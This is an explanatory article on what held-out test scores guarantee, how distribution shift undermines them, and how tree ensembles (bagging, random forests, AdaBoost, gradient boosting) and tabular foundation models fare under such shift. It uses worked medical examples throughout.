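# Held-out accuracy and the reliability of classifiers under distribution shift

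## What a held-out test score measures

A classifier assigns a case to a class based on its recorded features, such as labelling a patient "diseased" or "healthy", or predicting whether a loan applicant will repay or default. Developers usually fit it to past cases with known outcomes, then judge it by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on records from the same dataset that were not used for fitting. Users then apply the classifier to cases from outside that dataset, often from another hospital or a later year. If those cases differ statistically from the ones in the dataset, which is called distribution shift, the classifier's accuracy may be lower than the held-out figure, or occasionally higher, and the size of the difference is hard to know in advance.

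### Tables, training records and test records

Many classifiers in medicine, lending and public administration work on tabular data, where each row is an observation, such as a patient, and each column is a feature, such as age. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that every value in a grayscale image is an intensity, while one row of a table can mix continuous numbers on very different scales with unordered categories. Neural networks excel on images and text but often have trouble with this mixture.

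Tree ensembles are therefore the usual tool for tables. A decision tree sorts a record by testing one column at a time (for example, whether the marker is above 40), and an ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. *TabFM* (2026) attributes the ensembles' success to these one-column tests, which handle mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales well. TabFM itself is a tabular foundation model, a newer kind of model. Developers pretrain these neural networks on many tables, and the networks then use a new table's labelled rows to make predictions without retraining.

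Any model's score on the records it was fitted to is almost useless as a measure of its performance on new cases if the dataset is small. A flexible model can fit accidents of its training records that do not recur in new cases, which is called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured this effect using data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They fitted a model of death within 28 days to random subsets of the data, using four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815 (explained below, this runs from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for perfect separation). Models built and scored on the same small subsets had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average these were far too high.

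The developer sets some records aside at random as a test set, fits the classifier on the rest, and counts correct predictions on the test set. Around 1960, Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs, made what may have been the first such split. He trained a character recogniser on the handwriting of 40 people and tested it on the handwriting of 10 others.

A single split wastes data, and in a small dataset it leaves too few records for both training and testing. Cross-validation uses every record for both. The developer divides the records into, say, ten equal groups, fits the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeats this until each group has been the test set once, and averages the ten scores. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove for ordinary linear regression that this average is a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to many hypothetical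 training sets from the same population than of the error of the developer's own model. The usual confidence interval around the average is also too narrow, because each record is used in both training and testing, which makes the ten scores correlated. In one simulation, with 90 records and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

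The MNIST images of handwritten digits, for decades a standard test for image classifiers, illustrate a further consequence of the random draw. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, recount that the original training digits came from two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the original test digits from five hundred high school students. The creators of MNIST shuffled the two sources together and split them again. After that, a test score measured performance on the mixture, and no longer measured how well a classifier trained on the employees' writing performed on the students' writing, which is arguably the more interesting question.

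The source population is the one a dataset's records represent, and the target population is the one where people use the classifier. Performance on the source population is in-distribution (ID), and performance on a different population is out-of-distribution (OOD). The shift gap is the classifier's performance on the target population minus its held-out performance on the source population, so it is negative when the classifier does worse on the target. Random splitting always yields an ID score. Collins and colleagues object to authors who call the two halves of a random split "independent" data, since both come from one source. Testing a finished model on data from other places, times or investigators is a separate exercise called external validation.

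A source population can also be narrower than it looks. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, cite a 2017 competition to predict from a CT scan who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The selection criteria for the scans included being a smoker and having had no recent pneumonia, so the winner's score on left-out scans measured performance on people who met those criteria, not on everyone a hospital might scan.

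### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

A deliberately simple example makes the measures concrete. In one hospital, 20% of patients have a high level of some blood marker. Of these, 90% have a certain disease; of the remaining patients, 5% have it. The classifier predicts disease when the marker is high and health otherwise. Its accuracy is

$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.18 + 0.76 = 0.94.$$

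Out of 1,000 patients, the rule classifies 940 correctly. It raises 20 false alarms and misses 40 sick people. A rule that classified everyone as healthy would be right 78% of the time, because 22% of patients have the disease.

Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, which in medicine they almost never are. The relative harm of the two errors should determine the decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a doctor acts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Advanced surgery is commonly recommended at a risk of 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. At such a low threshold, a model with wrong risk estimates can have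 higher accuracy than one with correct estimates. Suppose a group of patients has a true risk of 20%. A model that correctly gives them 20% puts them all above the threshold and classifies about one in five correctly. A model that wrongly gives them 5% puts them all below it and classifies about four in five correctly, but every patient in the group with a malignant tumour would go without the operation.

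AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. In the example hospital, 82% of the sick and under 3% of the healthy have a high marker. A sick patient scores higher than a healthy one in 79.7% of pairs and ties in another 19.8%, so the AUROC is about 0.90.

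AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, though no woman would then reach the threshold for surgery. The change would damage calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The marker rule is perfectly calibrated in its own hospital if it assigns a risk of 90% to a high marker and 5% to a low one. A change of population can ruin calibration while barely changing AUROC, so it matters which measure a reported drop refers to.

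### The sampling guarantee

The 94% above is the rule's true accuracy in the source hospital. In practice nobody knows that number, and the developer has only a count of correct predictions on a finite test set. Suppose the test set has 5,000 records and the rule gets 4,700 right. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes each test record as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with a fixed, unknown probability. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution. The usual 95% interval approximates this distribution by a bell curve:

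$$0.94 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{5000}} \approx 0.94 \pm 0.007,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points either way.

Hoeffding's inequality, a bound from 1963, does without the bell curve. For $n$ independent test records, observed accuracy $\hat{a}$ and true accuracy $a$,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{a} - a| \geq t\right) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which for 5,000 records is 0.019, or 1.9 points. This interval is nearly three times as wide as the bell-curve interval because it has to hold for any true accuracy and any number of records. With 300 errors the bell curve is a fine approximation, and most people would report the narrower interval. The approximation breaks down when errors are rare. Langford gives the example of a test with no errors, where the usual formula returns an interval of zero width, as if the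 classifier were known to be perfect. Under the binomial calculation, the true error rate after 100 records and no errors could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

Test sets in medicine are often small enough for sampling error to matter. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals in submissions for AI-enabled medical devices.

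The coin-toss argument requires the developer to choose the classifier before seeing the test records. If the developer fixes $k$ classifiers in advance, the guarantee weakens slowly as $k$ grows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a possible deviation of test accuracy from true accuracy on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $n$ test records. With 5,000 records, going from one classifier to a hundred widens the Hoeffding interval from ±1.9 points to ±2.9.

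But developers rarely fix their classifiers in advance. They look at a score, change something and look again, and the worst-case bias is then of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, far larger than for classifiers fixed in advance. This bias is easy to produce. For example, a developer could test 500 rules that guess at random on the same 5,000 records, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. Each remaining rule is right slightly more than half the time on these records by chance, and voting combines these small advantages. The combined rule will score about 57% on the test set, but its expected accuracy on new data is still 50%. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that reusing a test set in this way "can easily lead to overfitting to the holdout set itself", and propose a method for reusing one safely.

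In practice, reusing a test set seems to cause less overfitting than the worst case would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants test repeatedly against one public holdout set before a fresh set determines the final ranking. It compared the public and final rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason may be that competing models resemble each other, so a thousand submissions overfit the test set much less than a thousand unrelated models would.

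Automated tuning on small datasets is more worrying. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven public collections of runs in which a program tried many settings of a learning algorithm and kept the one with the best validation score. Among the runs where tuning could improve performance, about 60% showed no harm from the repeated selection. In about 10%, the chosen setting did worse on fresh data than the first one tried. The long-established remedy is to tune on one set of records and keep another unused until the end.

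### The assumption, and the ways it fails

Both intervals rest on the assumption that the test records and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Langford calls this "the only unverifiable assumption" in his treatment. His example of predicting rain from pressure and cloud cover satisfies it imperfectly because today's weather resembles yesterday's, though days far enough apart are close to independent.

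When a classifier moves to a new population, the weak assumption is that the data come from the same distribution, and no amount of test data from the source hospital can fix that. Using five million records instead of 5,000 would shrink the usual interval around 94% to about 0.02 points either way, but the interval would still apply only to the source hospital. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a performance claim needs substantive assumptions connecting the evaluation data to the setting of use.

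Let $x$ stand for a case's features and $y$ for its outcome. A population is then a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the standard types of shift correspond to the factors of the joint distribution.

In covariate shift, the distribution of features $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y \mid x)$, the risk of a patient with given features, stays the same. Dockès and colleagues describe a study that discards poor-quality CT images. The remaining images are unrepresentative, but the relationship between an image and the tumour does not change.

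In label shift, the prevalence $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of features within each class, stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on a case-control study with equal numbers of infected and healthy people, then used on the general population, where far fewer are infected.

In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so patients with the same records as earlier patients now face a different risk. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) calls this a Y|X-shift and adds that source data may then provide little insight into the target, which makes it the hardest of the three shifts to handle.

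The types of shift can be hard to tell apart. A hospital with more high-marker patients also has more disease, even if the risk at each marker level is unchanged, so a change in prevalence does not prove label shift. Label shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$, by Bayes' rule, but in a way that the old and new prevalence fully determine. It therefore makes sense to reserve "concept shift" for changes in risk that the new prevalence cannot explain. Any of these shifts can be harmful or benign, depending on whether it lowers the classifier's performance, and even a large shift can be benign.

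### Three claims that people rest on the score

Someone who cites the marker rule's 94% as a reason to use it in another hospital may be making any of three claims, each needing different evidence.

The most literal claim is that the rule will also be about 94% accurate at the other hospital. This follows from the sampling guarantee if the two hospitals have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. If the distributions differ, the claim holds only if the differences happen to leave accuracy about the same.

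A weaker claim is that if one classifier beats another on held-out records, it will also beat it in the new hospital. This could be true even if both lost ten points of accuracy there. Even within the source population, a ranking is easier to establish than an accuracy level. Suppose two classifiers score 94% and 93% on the same 5,000 records. They disagree on 150 records, and the first is right on 100 of those and the second on 50. Their separate confidence intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is one point plus or minus about half a point, which leaves little doubt that the first is more accurate on that population.

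There is some evidence that models' accuracy rankings hold up better on new data than their accuracy scores do. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt reports that researchers built an image dataset, ImageNot, to be as unlike the well-known ImageNet collection as possible in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy scores, however, do not replicate even between similar datasets. This evidence comes from image models retrained on the new data, so it does not directly cover a hospital that applies a classifier trained elsewhere to its patient tables without retraining it.

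The third claim is that the rule's accuracy will not fall much below 92.1%, the lower end of the Hoeffding interval, in any population. Someone responsible for patients would want this guarantee most, but the held-out score gives no support for it outside the source population. The rule would be wrong every time in a hospital where every high-marker patient was healthy and every other patient sick, and such a hospital cannot be ruled out from the 5,000 records collected at the first one. That example is extreme, but excluding it, or a more plausible hospital where accuracy is 70%, requires knowledge from outside the test set about how far the new population can differ from the old.

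## How bagging and boosting gain accuracy, and what the gain depends on

For roughly two decades, ensembles of decision trees had the best held-out accuracy on many kinds of tabular data. The two main ways to build them are bagging and boosting. Bagging fits many trees to random resamples of the training records and averages their predictions. Boosting fits trees one after another, each mainly to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods reduce errors that a single tree makes on the source population. How much of that gain carries over to a target population depends on which kind of error the ensemble removes and whether the same kind dominates there.

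### Growing one tree

The algorithm that grows a tree starts with all the training records in one group. It tries every cut-off in every column and keeps the cut that best separates the classes. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals $2p(1-p)$ for two classes, where $p$ is the share of sick patients in the group. It is 0 for a group of only sick or only healthy patients and 0.5 for an even mixture.

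In the example hospital, 22% of patients are sick, so the starting impurity is 0.343. Cutting on the blood marker produces a high-marker group (a fifth of the patients, 90% sick) with impurity 0.18 and a low-marker group (5% sick) with impurity 0.095. The weighted average is 0.112. The algorithm then searches for the best cut inside each group and repeats this until the groups are small or no cut lowers the impurity. The final groups are called leaves. The tree's predicted risk for a new patient is the share of sick patients among the training records in the leaf where the patient's record falls.

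Deep trees fit their training records closely but are unstable. If two columns separate the classes almost equally well, changing a few records can switch the first cut from one column to the other, which changes every later cut. Two developers with different samples from the same hospital could get quite different trees.

### Bagging, and why averaging stops helping

The statistician Leo Breiman proposed bagging in the 1990s as a remedy for this instability. The developer draws $N$ records at random, with replacement, from the $N$ training records and fits a tree to them. After repeating this $B$ times, the developer takes a majority vote of the $B$ trees or averages their predicted risks. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (Opitz and Maclin, 2011; first published in 1999) illustrates the resampling with eight records. One draw gives records 2, 7, 8, 3, 7, 6, 3 and 1, so records 3 and 7 appear twice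 and records 4 and 5 are missing. A tree fitted to such a draw may well be less accurate than a tree fitted to all eight records, but the vote of many such trees is usually more accurate.

Voting would reduce error much more if the trees made their mistakes independently. A majority vote of 25 independent classifiers that are each wrong 35% of the time is wrong only 6% of the time, and its error goes to zero as more such classifiers are added. Trees fitted to overlapping resamples of one dataset are far from independent, and we can calculate how much this reduces the gain from voting.

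Take one patient, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single tree's prediction for that patient over repeated draws of the training data. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predictions of any two trees. The variance of the sum of $B$ predictions has $B$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $B(B-1)$ covariance terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $B^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.$$

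With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $B = 100$, this is $0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307$. Ten trees would give 0.37, and a million would still give about 0.3. Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The total can't fall below the first term, which is set by the correlation between trees.

Random forests, which Breiman published in 2001, lower that floor. They work like bagging, except that at each cut the algorithm may choose only from a small random subset of the columns, often about the square root of their number. If the marker is the strongest column, nearly every bagged tree starts with it, whereas many trees in a random forest have to start with another column. Each tree is then a little worse, but the trees resemble each other less. If $\sigma^2$ rises to 1.2 while $\rho$ falls to 0.1, the variance of 100 averaged trees drops from 0.307 to 0.131.

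Averaging does not change the bias. If every tree tends to predict 10 points too low for some patient, so does their average. Developers therefore usually grow deep trees for bagging, which have little bias and a lot of variance. Error is harder to divide into bias and variance for majority votes, and Opitz and Maclin cite experiments in which bagging reduced a bias term too.

### Out-of-bag error

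Bagging also provides an error estimate without extra fitting. The chance that a given record is missing from one resample is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, which is about 37% for any sizeable $N$. In an ensemble of 500 trees, about 184 trees never used a particular patient's record. The developer uses only those trees to predict that patient's outcome, does the same for every other patient, and counts the mistakes. The result, called the out-of-bag error, behaves much like a cross-validated error.

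But the left-out patients come from the same table, so out-of-bag error is an in-distribution measure, like held-out accuracy. A forest in the example hospital might have an out-of-bag error of 6%, and this figure would be the same whether or not the second hospital resembled the first. Out-of-bag error can even underestimate the error on new patients at the first hospital. If the table has several visits per patient, the resample often includes another visit by the same patient as a left-out visit, and the trees may in effect use features that identify the patient to make the prediction. Resampling whole patients instead of visits fixes this.

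### AdaBoost

Boosting changes the training sample in response to earlier mistakes. In AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, every training record starts with weight $1/N$. The algorithm fits a classifier, often a very small tree, and adds up the weights of the records it misclassifies. Call this weighted error $\epsilon$. It then multiplies the weight of each misclassified record by

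$$\beta = \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The next classifier trains on the reweighted records, or on a sample drawn with those weights as probabilities. At the end, the classifiers vote, and each vote counts $\log \beta$.

Suppose there are ten records and the first classifier gets two wrong. Then $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 4$. After rescaling, each missed record has weight 0.25 and each of the others 0.0625, so the two missed records together hold half the total weight. The update always leaves the previous classifier with a weighted error of exactly 50%, which forces the next classifier to find something new. A classifier with an error of 50% on its own weighted sample would get a vote of $\log 1 = 0$.

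Breiman's variant, called arcing, gives each record a selection probability proportional to $1 + m^4$, where $m$ is the number of earlier classifiers that misclassified it, and then counts all votes equally. A record that three classifiers have misclassified is 82 times as likely to enter the next sample as one that none has. Breiman had no theoretical reason for using the fourth power; he tried several exponents and kept the one that worked.

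### Gradient boosting

Widely used boosting programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost use gradient boosting, which Jerome Friedman developed around 2000. It fits each new tree directly to the current errors instead of reweighting the training examples.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the algorithm keeps a running score for each patient on the log-odds scale. Every score starts at the log-odds of the overall prevalence, which in the example hospital is $\ln(0.22/0.78) = -1.27$. In each round the algorithm converts the scores into risks and subtracts each risk from the patient's outcome (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) to get a residual. In the first round the residual is 0.78 for every sick patient and −0.22 for every healthy one. The algorithm then fits a small tree to the residuals, computes the step that most reduces the loss in each leaf, and adds that step, scaled down by the learning rate,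 to the scores of the patients in the leaf.

With one cut on the marker and a learning rate of 0.1, the first round raises the predicted risk of high-marker patients from 22% to about 30% and lowers that of the others to about 20%. Later rounds bring the two groups closer to their true risks of 90% and 5%. With more columns, later trees pick up patterns that the early ones missed, so a sum of several hundred shallow trees can represent a relationship that no single shallow tree could. Boosting therefore removes bias as well as variance. Too many trees can fit chance patterns in the training data, so developers usually stop adding trees when the score on validation records stops improving. Those records normally come from the same dataset, so the stopping point suits that dataset's population.

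### The margin bound

In early experiments with AdaBoost, test error often kept falling after the ensemble already classified every training record correctly. Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee offered an explanation in the late 1990s based on margins. The margin of a record is the share of the (weighted) vote for the right class minus the share for the wrong one. If 20 of 25 equal votes are right, the margin is 0.6. Once every training record is classified correctly, further rounds of boosting don't change the training predictions, but they keep raising the smallest margins.

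Write the outcome $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$ and the weighted vote as $f(x)$, between $-1$ and $1$, so that the margin is $y f(x)$. Let $S$ be a sample of $N$ training records drawn independently from a population $D$, and let $H$ be the finite set of classifiers from which the algorithm can choose in each round. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, for every weighted vote and every $\theta > 0$,

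$$\Pr_D[y f(x) \le 0] \;\le\; \Pr_S[y f(x) \le \theta] + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log N \,\log |H|}{N\theta^2} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

The left side is the ensemble's true error rate. The first term on the right is the share of training records with a margin of at most $\theta$. The number of rounds does not appear on either side, so an ensemble of a thousand trees need not overfit more than an ensemble of ten, provided its margins are large.

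The bound is loose. With 5,000 records, $\log|H| = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the first term under the square root alone contributes about 0.26, or 26 percentage points of error, before counting the constant hidden in the $O$. Margins also don't fully explain test error, even qualitatively. Breiman built a boosting variant that achieved larger minimum margins than AdaBoost but had higher test error.

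A tighter bound would not help in another hospital, though, because it would still apply only to $D$, the distribution that $S$ came from. If 25 trees all follow the marker rule, they agree on every patient, and 94% of the patients in the first hospital have the maximum margin of 1. If high-marker patients in the second hospital are mostly healthy, the trees will be unanimously wrong about most of them.

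### An early comparison on 23 datasets

Opitz and Maclin ran one of the standard early comparisons of these methods, using 23 public datasets that ranged in size from 57 records of labour contracts to 20,000 images of letters, each reduced to 16 numerical features. On each dataset they compared a single decision tree with ensembles of 25 trees built by bagging, arcing and AdaBoost, then did the same with small neural networks. They averaged the results of five runs of ten-fold cross-validation.

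In their results for trees, bagging had a lower error rate than the single tree on 21 of the 23 datasets and the same rate on the other two. AdaBoost beat the single tree on 21 and did worse on two. AdaBoost had a lower error rate than bagging on 16 datasets, a higher rate on six and the same rate on one. AdaBoost's largest gains were bigger than its losses. On the letters dataset, a single tree was wrong 14.0% of the time, bagged trees 7.0% and boosted trees 3.9%. Its losses included a diabetes dataset, where its error was 25.7% against 24.4% for bagging, and a dataset of congressional votes, where it raised a single tree's error from 3.6% to 4.8%. In a sign test over the 23 datasets, each kind of ensemble was significantly better than its single classifier, and no kind was significantly better than another.

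With neural networks, AdaBoost raised the error on four of the 23 datasets. On the Cleveland heart disease data, the error rose from 18.6% to 21.1% with AdaBoost but fell to 17.0% with bagging. Opitz and Maclin suspected that the cause was noise, meaning wrong labels or wrong feature values. A good classifier should disagree with a wrong label, but AdaBoost raises the record's weight each time a classifier does so. If three classifiers in a row, each with a weighted error of 20%, disagree with the label, the record ends up with 64 times the weight of one they all got right.

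They tested this by adding noise to four of the datasets at rates of 5% to 30%. As noise increased, bagging's advantage over a single network generally grew, while AdaBoost's lagged behind and sometimes vanished. On artificial data with a straight boundary between the classes and 20% of the points mislabelled, bagging's error stayed level as they added networks, but AdaBoost's could rise. Modern gradient boosting is less sensitive to mislabelled points because, with the usual log loss, a residual can never exceed 1, which limits the effect of a single wrong label on each new tree.

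Opitz and Maclin measured each method's gain as its error divided by that of the single classifier, then correlated the gains on decision trees with those on neural networks across the datasets. The correlation was 0.63 for AdaBoost and −0.11 for bagging. AdaBoost's gain thus seems to depend heavily on the data, and much less on the classifier it boosts. All of these numbers are cross-validated, so they describe gains within each dataset's own population. The datasets are also small by current standards, and the best tree programs have changed a great deal since the study.

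### Where tree ensembles stand in 2026

On ordinary tables with a random split, tree ensembles have lost their lead. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched the main leaderboard, *TabArena*, with 51 datasets that they selected by hand from 1,053 candidates. It ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000 points. A 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of comparisons. At the launch in June 2025, boosted trees were still among the strongest methods. CatBoost ranked first when each method used only its single best configuration. When methods could also average many configurations, a neural network called TabM ranked first, and LightGBM was still in the top three. Tabular foundation models did best on small datasets, but many of them could not yet handle larger ones.

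Fifteen months later the ranking was very different. The figures below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, which sells such a foundation model. Apart from TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM, the methods are tuned and ensembled unless the table marks them as default. Improvability is the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if its user switched to the best method on each dataset.

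| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability | Fitting time, seconds per 1,000 rows | Prediction time, seconds per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,866 | 7.0% | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabFM | foundation model | 1,780 | 6.1% | 17 | 7.0 |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,474 | 14.3% | 2,951 | 12 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,404 | 16.4% | 417 | 2.6 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,394 | 16.1% | 1,346 | 0.34 |
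| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,352 | 17.1% | 693 | 1.7 |
| XGBoost, default | boosted trees | 1,203 | 20.1% | 1.9 | 0.12 |

The 462 points between TabPFN-3.5 and LightGBM correspond to an expected win rate of about 93%. Elo is based on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin. The improvability column, which takes the margin into account, shows a real but less lopsided difference. The gap is no longer confined to small tables. On TabArena's 15 datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5 has 2,293 points, compared with 1,600 for CatBoost, the best tree program there.

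Prior Labs has a stake in these results, but rival developers report similar ones. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another foundation model, which scored 1,676 on TabArena and ranked only 11th of 99 entries. Elo scores depend slightly on which competitors are included, so 1,676 is not exactly comparable with the scores in the table, but it is far above that of any tree program.

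Tree ensembles still have some advantages. Default boosted trees train in seconds on an ordinary processor and predict fast, and tree ensembles remain competitive on very large tables. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets whose authors include developers of foundation models, found that tuned trees and neural networks outperformed foundation models on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on tasks where the test records come from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. The report on TabPFN-3.5, published three months later, describes a much smaller gap, though tuned neural networks still did best on the tasks with new groups.

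TabArena excluded datasets with distribution shift, so its ranking shows which models do best in-distribution. A foundation model also predicts from labelled rows of the source population, so replacing trees with one does not solve the problem if those rows misrepresent the target population.

### Beyond the range of the training data

Some effects of a shift on a tree ensemble follow from how trees work. Suppose the training patients are aged 20 to 70. A tree can place an age cut only between ages that occur in its training records, so its highest possible cut is between 69 and 70. A 90-year-old and a 70-year-old therefore fall on the same side of every age cut in every tree, and they get the same score if their other features are the same.

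Suppose the true risk of a disease rises by half a percentage point per year of age, from 10% at age 20 to 35% at age 70 and 45% at age 90. If a tree's leaf for the oldest patients holds those aged 66 to 70, whose average risk is 34%, the tree will also predict 34% for a 90-year-old, which is 11 points too low.

Neither bagging nor boosting helps beyond age 70, because each tree's prediction is flat there, and so is any average or sum of the trees. A logistic regression would continue the trend it found between ages 20 and 70, which is better in this example but would be worse if the risk levelled off in old age.

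The error doesn't affect accuracy at a decision threshold of 50%, because both 34% and 45% count as "healthy". But if doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 40%, those who rely on the ensemble will leave every such 90-year-old untreated.

The expected squared error of the ensemble's risk estimate is the square of its bias plus the variance of the average. If a single tree's prediction has a standard deviation of 5 points, then $\sigma^2 = 25$, and with $\rho = 0.3$ and $B = 100$ as before, the variance of the average is about 7.7. For a 68-year-old, where the bias might be 1 point, averaging cuts the squared error from $1 + 25 = 26$ to $1 + 7.7 = 8.7$, a reduction of two-thirds. For the 90-year-old, where the bias is 11 points, it cuts the squared error from $121 + 25 = 146$ to $121 + 7.7 = 128.7$, a reduction of only 12%. The same ensemble helps much less in the second case because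 most of the error is bias that all the trees share, which averaging does not reduce.

The trees' disagreement would not give a warning either, because their predictions vary exactly as much for the 90-year-old as for the same patient at 70. An ensemble can therefore be badly wrong about a patient even when its trees mostly agree.

Concept shift also causes shared errors inside the training range. If high-marker patients have a 90% risk in the first hospital and 60% in the second, every tree that uses the marker will have learned the 90% risk, and adding trees will only make the estimate of that risk more precise.

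### When the training data are thin but present

Covariate shift can also move patients into a region where the training data are sparse instead of missing. The main problem there is variance, which averaging can reduce. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, calculated the size of this reduction in a simplified model of a forest.

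One worked example has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1. Target cases are spread evenly over that range, while source cases have density $(\alpha+1)x^{\alpha}$, which is close to zero near $x = 0$. A larger $\alpha$ means a more severe shift. With $\alpha = 2$, a tenth of the target cases have $x$ below 0.1, but only one source case in a thousand does, which is about five records in a training set of 5,000.

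A tree divides the range into cells and predicts the average outcome of the training records in a case's cell. Near zero, that cell often contains one record or none, so the prediction is wild. A second tree with different random cuts gives a different cell around the same point. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly study an estimator that pools the training records from all these cells. Their measure of how badly a shift hurts is

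the average, over random target cases $x$, of

$$\frac{1}{s(x)},$$

with $s(x)$ standing for the share of the source population that falls in at least one of the cells that the trees put around $x$. The measure is large when target cases land in cells that few source cases reach. It can only fall as the ensemble grows, because the union of more cells covers at least as much ground.

In the example, the measure is infinite with $\alpha$ trees or fewer. With at least $\alpha + 2$ trees (four when $\alpha = 2$), the ensemble's error shrinks at the best rate that any method can guarantee. The practical advice is to expect to need more trees when the shift is more severe.

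The best possible rate is still slower under the shift. If the outcome varies smoothly with the feature (technically, if the relationship is Lipschitz), the squared error falls in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ when $\alpha = 2$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ without the shift. A hundred times as many training records would cut the error by a factor of 10 instead of about 22. Averaging lets a forest reach the slower rate but cannot recover the information lost to the shift.

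The theory covers regression, where the outcome is a number, so it does not directly apply to classification accuracy. It also assumes that the algorithm places its cuts at random without looking at the data, unlike real random forests and boosted trees. And it requires the target's range to lie inside the source's range, which rules out the 90-year-old. The result is consistent with experiments in which ensembles degrade less than single models under covariate shift. But in the example, any practical forest already has more trees than the result requires, so adding trees to a forest of 500 is unlikely to help.

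### When the best setting at home is the worst elsewhere

Developers normally choose an ensemble's settings by cross-validation on the source data. *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (Young and Bühlmann, 2026) shows how this can lead to poor choices when the records come in groups, such as repeated measurements of the same person.

A standard forest predicts the plain average of the outcomes in a leaf. A clustered forest instead uses a weighted calculation that accounts for the correlation between records in the same group. One parameter controls how strongly the correlation affects the calculation, and setting it to 0 gives a standard forest. When the outcomes within a group are correlated, this weighting can make the predictions much more precise.

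One simulation used 10,000 groups of four records each. The single feature followed a bell curve around 0, and the true outcome rose smoothly with it. The noise in each group's four outcomes had a correlation of 0.8 and was much larger for records with negative feature values than for those with positive ones. The simulation measured prediction error on the training distribution and under pure covariate shift, with the feature between 1 and 2.

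On the training distribution, a standard forest had a mean squared error of 0.00347. Tuning the weighting to minimise error there cut it by about half, to 0.00171. On the shifted distribution, the tuned forest's error was 0.000707, more than twice the standard forest's 0.000316.

Both forests were more accurate after the shift than before it, because the new cases lay where the data were least noisy. But the shift also reversed which forest was more accurate, and the usual check for a drop in performance would have missed this.

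This is probably because the weighting links each record to the others in its group. Parameters that are best on average over the training data mostly reduce error in the noisy region, where error can fall the most, and they let some of that noise into predictions for the less noisy region. The best parameter for the training distribution was about 0.55, but every smaller value, including 0, did better on the shifted cases.

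Young and Bühlmann also prove that the loss has no upper limit. For any factor, there is a training distribution and a shift for which the parameter that is best in training gives a variance at least that many times worse than the best achievable.

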